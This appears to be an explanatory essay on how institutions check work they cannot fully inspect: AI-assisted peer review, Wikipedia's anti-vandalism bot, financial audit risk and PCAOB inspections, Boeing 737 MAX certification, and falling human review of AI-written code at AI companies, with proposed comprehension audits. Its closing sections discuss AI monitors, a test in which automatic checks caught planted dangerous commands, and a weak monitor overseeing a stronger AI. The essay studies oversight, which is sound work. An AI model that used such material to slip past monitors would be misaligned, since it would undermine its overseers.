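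All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether AI would keep out bad ones. The scientists had no list of each paper's true errors, so they could count the correct criticisms but not the errors that no reviewer caught.

Journals and conferences are using AI reviews. The AI conference AAAI-26 used them on all 22,977 submissions to its main track. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21 percent of the reviews at another major AI conference. An editor who doesn't know that AI wrote some of her reviews may think she has three independent opinions when two come from similar models.

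### Publishing first and checking later

Wikipedia publishes most edits immediately and relies on finding the bad ones afterward. On the English version, a program called ClueBot NG scores each new edit on how likely it is to be vandalism and undoes those above a threshold. The bot's operators set the threshold by first choosing what share of good edits they are willing to undo by accident, whereas Chow's rule sets it according to how harmful each kind of mistake is. By their figures, a limit of 0.1 percent lets the bot catch about 40 percent of vandalism, and a limit of 0.25 percent about 55 percent.

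Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. At the stricter limit, the bot undoes 2,000 of them along with 95 good edits, and leaves 3,000 for people to find. At the looser limit, it undoes 750 more bad edits and about 143 more good ones. The stricter limit makes sense if volunteers can deal with the remaining vandalism, because a newcomer may not come back if the bot undoes their first honest edit.

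Some volunteers watch a list of recent changes, and others follow particular articles. The bot stopped working for several periods in 2011, and Geiger and Halfaker studied what happened without it in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). People eventually undid the bad edits, but the typical delay nearly doubled. The bot therefore saved time rather than catching bad edits that people couldn't, and the volunteers could take over when it failed.

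This arrangement suits Wikipedia because the site keeps every old version of an article, so anyone can undo a bad edit in seconds. Most vandalism is also easy to recognize, even for someone who knows nothing about the subject, but plausible falsehoods last longer. In 2005, the biography of the journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the Kennedy assassinations for about four months.

AI can now produce plausible text in any quantity. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule letting administrators delete an article without the usual discussion if it shows clear signs that a chatbot wrote it and nobody checked it. One such sign is a reference to a book or paper that doesn't exist. A volunteer can discover that with a quick search, but has to read a real reference to find out whether it supports the article.

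## Auditing the producer as well as the product

Nobody outside a large company can check its millions of transactions, and few people outside an aircraft maker can judge its flight software. Institutions therefore examine some of the work itself, along with the people, records and controls behind it. Deming wanted factories to improve their process instead of relying on inspection, while an audit helps outsiders judge whether they can trust a process they don't run.

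### The audit risk model

Companies publish financial statements, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on whether those statements are fair. The auditor looks for material misstatements, meaning errors or fraud big enough to matter to an investor. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American listed companies, defines the risks involved in PCAOB's *AS 1101*. Audit risk is the risk that the auditor gives the wrong opinion on statements that are materially misstated. It depends on three other risks:

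- Inherent risk is the chance of a material misstatement if the company had no controls.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's controls, such as a second signature on large payments, fail to prevent or correct it.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it.

Auditors often combine them by multiplying:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor wants an audit risk of 5 percent and puts inherent risk at 80 percent and control risk at 50 percent. Of 100 such companies, 80 would have a material misstatement without controls, and the controls would prevent or correct 40 of those. The other 40 misstatements reach the auditor, who can miss at most five. Detection risk can therefore be at most 5 / 40, or 12.5 percent.

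The table shows how the auditor's work depends on the controls. The last column is based on the assumptions that the accounts are materially misstated if at least 5 percent of their items are wrong, and that the auditor tests items at random, would recognize any error and finds none.

| Control risk | Misstated accounts that reach the auditor, per 100 companies | Highest detection risk | Items to test |
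|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 62.5% | 10 |
| 50% | 40 | 12.5% | 41 |
| 100% | 80 | 6.25% | 55 |

Good controls save the auditor work, but she has to test them before relying on them. PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives an example in which the auditor can accept a control that people skip up to 5 percent of the time. If she checks 60 transactions and people applied the control to all of them, she can rely on it. If they skipped it twice or more, she may decide that she can't. A skipped control isn't necessarily an error in the accounts, since a payment without the required approval may still be legitimate. A signature also doesn't prove that the signer read the document.

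The insurer's escaped errors follow the same pattern. Its AI gets 5 percent of claims wrong, and its staff stop 54 percent of those errors (a reach of 60 percent times a catch rate of 90 percent). An auditor would call the staff's review a control with a control risk of 46 percent, so the escape rate is 5 percent × 46 percent, or 2.3 percent. But the insurer's figures are shares of individual claims, while an auditor estimates the chance that the accounts as a whole are materially wrong.

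The PCAOB warns that the model isn't a complete formula. The inputs are judgments, and if the controls in the example don't work at all, the real audit risk is 10 percent instead of 5. Multiplying the risks also gives the wrong result if the auditor bases detection risk on ordinary errors, because a manager who forges an invoice to get past the controls may well fool the auditor too. A sample of recorded debts can't reveal debts that the company never recorded, so to find those the auditor has to start from another source, such as payments the company made later.

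### Inspecting the auditors

A company pays for its own audit, so an auditor who objects too often may lose the client. The investors who depend on her opinion usually have little say in choosing her. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, critics pointed out that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. Companies still pay their auditors, but a 2002 law restricted such services, moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the company's board, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audits.

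The PCAOB selects audits mostly by risk and looks for cases where the auditor didn't have enough evidence for the opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
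| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

For the four largest firms combined, the rate fell from 20 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2025, while the earlier trend pointed to 14 to 17 percent. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall occurring by chance at 1 in 14,000 and suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has cut the regulator's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The PCAOB has not published a study explaining the improvement, although it did so the year before. The post describes its suspicion of leniency as speculation, since the law keeps the inspection process confidential.

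Some of the improvement is probably real, because rates were already falling before the new board arrived. The 8 percent rate also isn't far outside the historical range, since the four firms' combined rate was 12 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. But the published rates can't show how much of the fall comes from better audits. The insurer has the same problem when its staff make fewer corrections. A second team could measure this by inspecting some of the same audits without seeing the first team's findings.

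A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality, the industry's own association, says in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. This is only partly reassuring, because a company restates its accounts only after someone has found the error.

### Boeing staff who certified for the regulator

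Financial auditors at least work for a different firm from the one they audit, but some of the people who check new aircraft for the US government work for the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that each new model meets its safety rules. It doesn't have enough engineers to examine everything, so it lets these employees act on its behalf. Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016, the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing.

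The delegated work covered plans that included MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines made the plane less stable in some conditions. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, and the pilots couldn't regain control. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

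The fullest account of what went wrong is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In 2016, a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about repeated activation of MCAS and about faulty sensor data. Colleagues dismissed some of the concerns or didn't investigate them thoroughly, and the employee didn't pass them on to the FAA. Boeing also didn't classify MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have attracted closer scrutiny. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic", while federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing didn't share the test result, and no rule required it to do so.

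The U.S. Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. Yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, part of the plane's flight control software, until after the first crash. Auditors who checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure would have found little wrong.

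The FAA had sensibly addressed the competence problem by delegating the work to the people who knew the aircraft best, but it then depended on them to report problems with their employer's product. In a draft internal survey that the House committee's staff cite, 43 percent of the FAA employees who responded thought the agency delegated too much, and 49 percent believed it wouldn't address safety concerns.

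In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems like MCAS, which act without a command from the crew. The law also set up an expert panel, which interviewed Boeing employees and reviewed the company's documents. The panel reported in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* that Boeing had reorganized the unit that acts for the FAA, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere. But it found that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members through their pay and furlough rankings. The Transportation Department's inspector general lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One concerns the rule for adding new technology to existing aircraft models, as Boeing did with MCAS.

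### More code for the same reviewers

AI companies also rely on their own staff to check work that few outsiders could judge, and AI now does much of that work. Bodkin and colleagues collect the companies' figures for code. Google says AI generates 75 percent of its new code, OpenAI puts its share at 80 percent, and Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it was adding to its products and systems. The companies may count differently, and none publishes a measure of how well its staff understand the code.

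The researchers therefore studied public code from 224 organizations involved in AI development. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The table covers changes with no detectable AI involvement and leaves out accounts that submit changes in bulk. The middle two rows are derived from the researchers' published totals.

| | January to March 2024 | June 2026 |
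|---|---|---|
| Share of changes that another person reviewed | 77% | 79% |
| Average lines in a reviewed change | 366 | 603 |
| Reviewers' comments per change | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Reviewers' comments per thousand lines | 4.0 | 1.8 |

Comments per thousand lines fell more because changes got longer than because each change received fewer comments. Reviewers wrote about 60 percent more comments in total in June 2026 than in an average month of early 2024, but the changes they reviewed contained 3.5 times as much code. This looks like the volume problem, where people work as hard as before or harder and still fall behind. However, comments are only a rough measure of attention, and some of these changes may contain AI-written code that left no trace. Reviewers made 1.4 comments per thousand lines on changes with detectable AI involvement.

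The decline is much steeper for 42 accounts that added at least 300 changes in a single quarter, usually with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20 percent in June 2026. Over the same period, the number of changes these accounts added without human review rose from about 400 a month to 6,200. Much of the fall in the review rate comes from newer projects, because people still reviewed 44 percent in projects active throughout the study. The researchers defined these accounts by number of changes, so they don't know how much of the code AI wrote.

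### Explaining the work without AI

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. Each audit covers one contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. A contribution may consist of hundreds of separate code changes. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible for all of it, however much AI did.

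Auditors, ideally from outside the company, choose a contribution and study it without telling the team. They call a meeting at short notice so that the team has no time to learn what it should already know. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. The team can use software to find and display material, but not AI to analyze it or answer questions. Every important aspect needs at least one team member who understands it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in general don't know.

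The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes specific gaps, or fail. After a failure, the company can't release anything that depends on the contribution until the team shows that it understands the work. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's permission to release. The team can appeal, and a failure shouldn't count against anyone in a performance review.

In an invented example, a team has built software that runs many versions of an experiment and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team explains the design well and says that the software ignores runs that stop early. When asked to show where it does this, they discover that it instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. An unfinished run could be selected as the best because of these filled-in scores, and nobody knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, even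 though a colleague had reviewed every change and all the usual statistics looked normal.

The insurer could adapt this by asking a reviewer to explain, without the AI's summary, why she approved a particular claim the day before. A reviewer who approves every claim without reading it couldn't answer.

### How many audits are enough

If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

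1 − (1 − f)^n

Bodkin and colleagues use this to calculate how many audits a company needs:

| Share that would fail | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The audits are meant to show whether a company is losing its understanding in general. A few audits can do that if the loss is widespread, but they miss nearly all individual failures. Even 22 audits without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13 percent.

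The calculation assumes that failures are independent, but they may well cluster by team. Suppose 5 percent of teams understand none of their work and the rest understand all of theirs. Auditing five contributions from each of nine teams takes 45 audits but has only a 37 percent chance of finding a failure, because the other four audits of each team add nothing to the first. Auditing one contribution from each of 45 teams brings the chance back to 90 percent. The table also assumes that auditors recognize every failure. If they recognize only 70 percent, they need 65 audits instead of 45.

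### Cost, rehearsal and safety

Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours of the company's own staff time. That is a small amount of work for a leading AI company, though the estimate excludes training the auditors and giving them access. A shortage of auditors may be a bigger obstacle than the time required, since auditors need to know as much as the researchers they question.

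The few organizations able to do this work have few possible clients, so offending one is risky. The strongest remedy Bodkin and colleagues suggest is to make outside audits compulsory and stop companies from choosing their auditor. That would go further than the rules for financial audits.

Teams might also rehearse for an audit. The short notice and follow-up questions are meant to prevent this, and protecting individuals from punishment gives them less reason to pretend. But a failed audit can hold up a release, so managers would still have a strong reason to coach their staff. For example, according to staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, Boeing inappropriately influenced the tests of how quickly pilots responded to an MCAS failure, which the FAA ran before letting the MAX fly again.

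A more basic objection is that a system can be unsafe even when people understand it. Bodkin and colleagues accept this and call the audits an early warning and a brake. In their second invented example, an engineer excludes an odd test result for a poor reason but can explain what she did and admits that she can't justify it. Her team passes the audit, with advice to be more rigorous. The MAX case supports both the audits and the objection. The committee's staff concluded that the plane's chief project engineer approved MCAS without fully understanding it, which a comprehension audit might have revealed. But the employee who raised concerns in 2016 understood the danger, and the information still didn't reach the FAA.

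### Whether people need to understand the work

Some researchers want AI to do AI research with only other AI systems reviewing the work. Bodkin and colleagues reply that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone has made a strong case that it is safe. They cite a 2024 statement by participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety that no AI should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, and they argue that people must understand the work to provide either.

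The case for automatic review is stronger than this reply suggests. In Anthropic's test, an automatic check blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than paid testers did. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) adds theoretical support by proving that a weak AI monitor with unknown biases can keep a stronger AI acting as people want, provided that people correctly design the set of rewards the monitor can choose from. But the proof assumes that the monitor can see the stronger AI's bias, which may be the hardest thing to find out about a real system.

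Human understanding of the code is useful even when the catch rate is high. If the AI that writes the code and the AI that reviews it share a blind spot, someone who knows what the code should do might notice the errors they both miss. She can also repair the system when the automatic tools fail.

Bodkin and colleagues ask for proof that AI review is adequate, but human understanding hasn't yet been proven adequate either. Their pilot would measure whether auditors agree with one another, how long the audits take and how many gaps they find, but not whether teams that pass build safer systems. A company could test that by planting known faults in its code and measuring how many the automatic reviewers catch, how many of the remaining faults people catch, and whether teams that passed their audits catch more than teams that failed.
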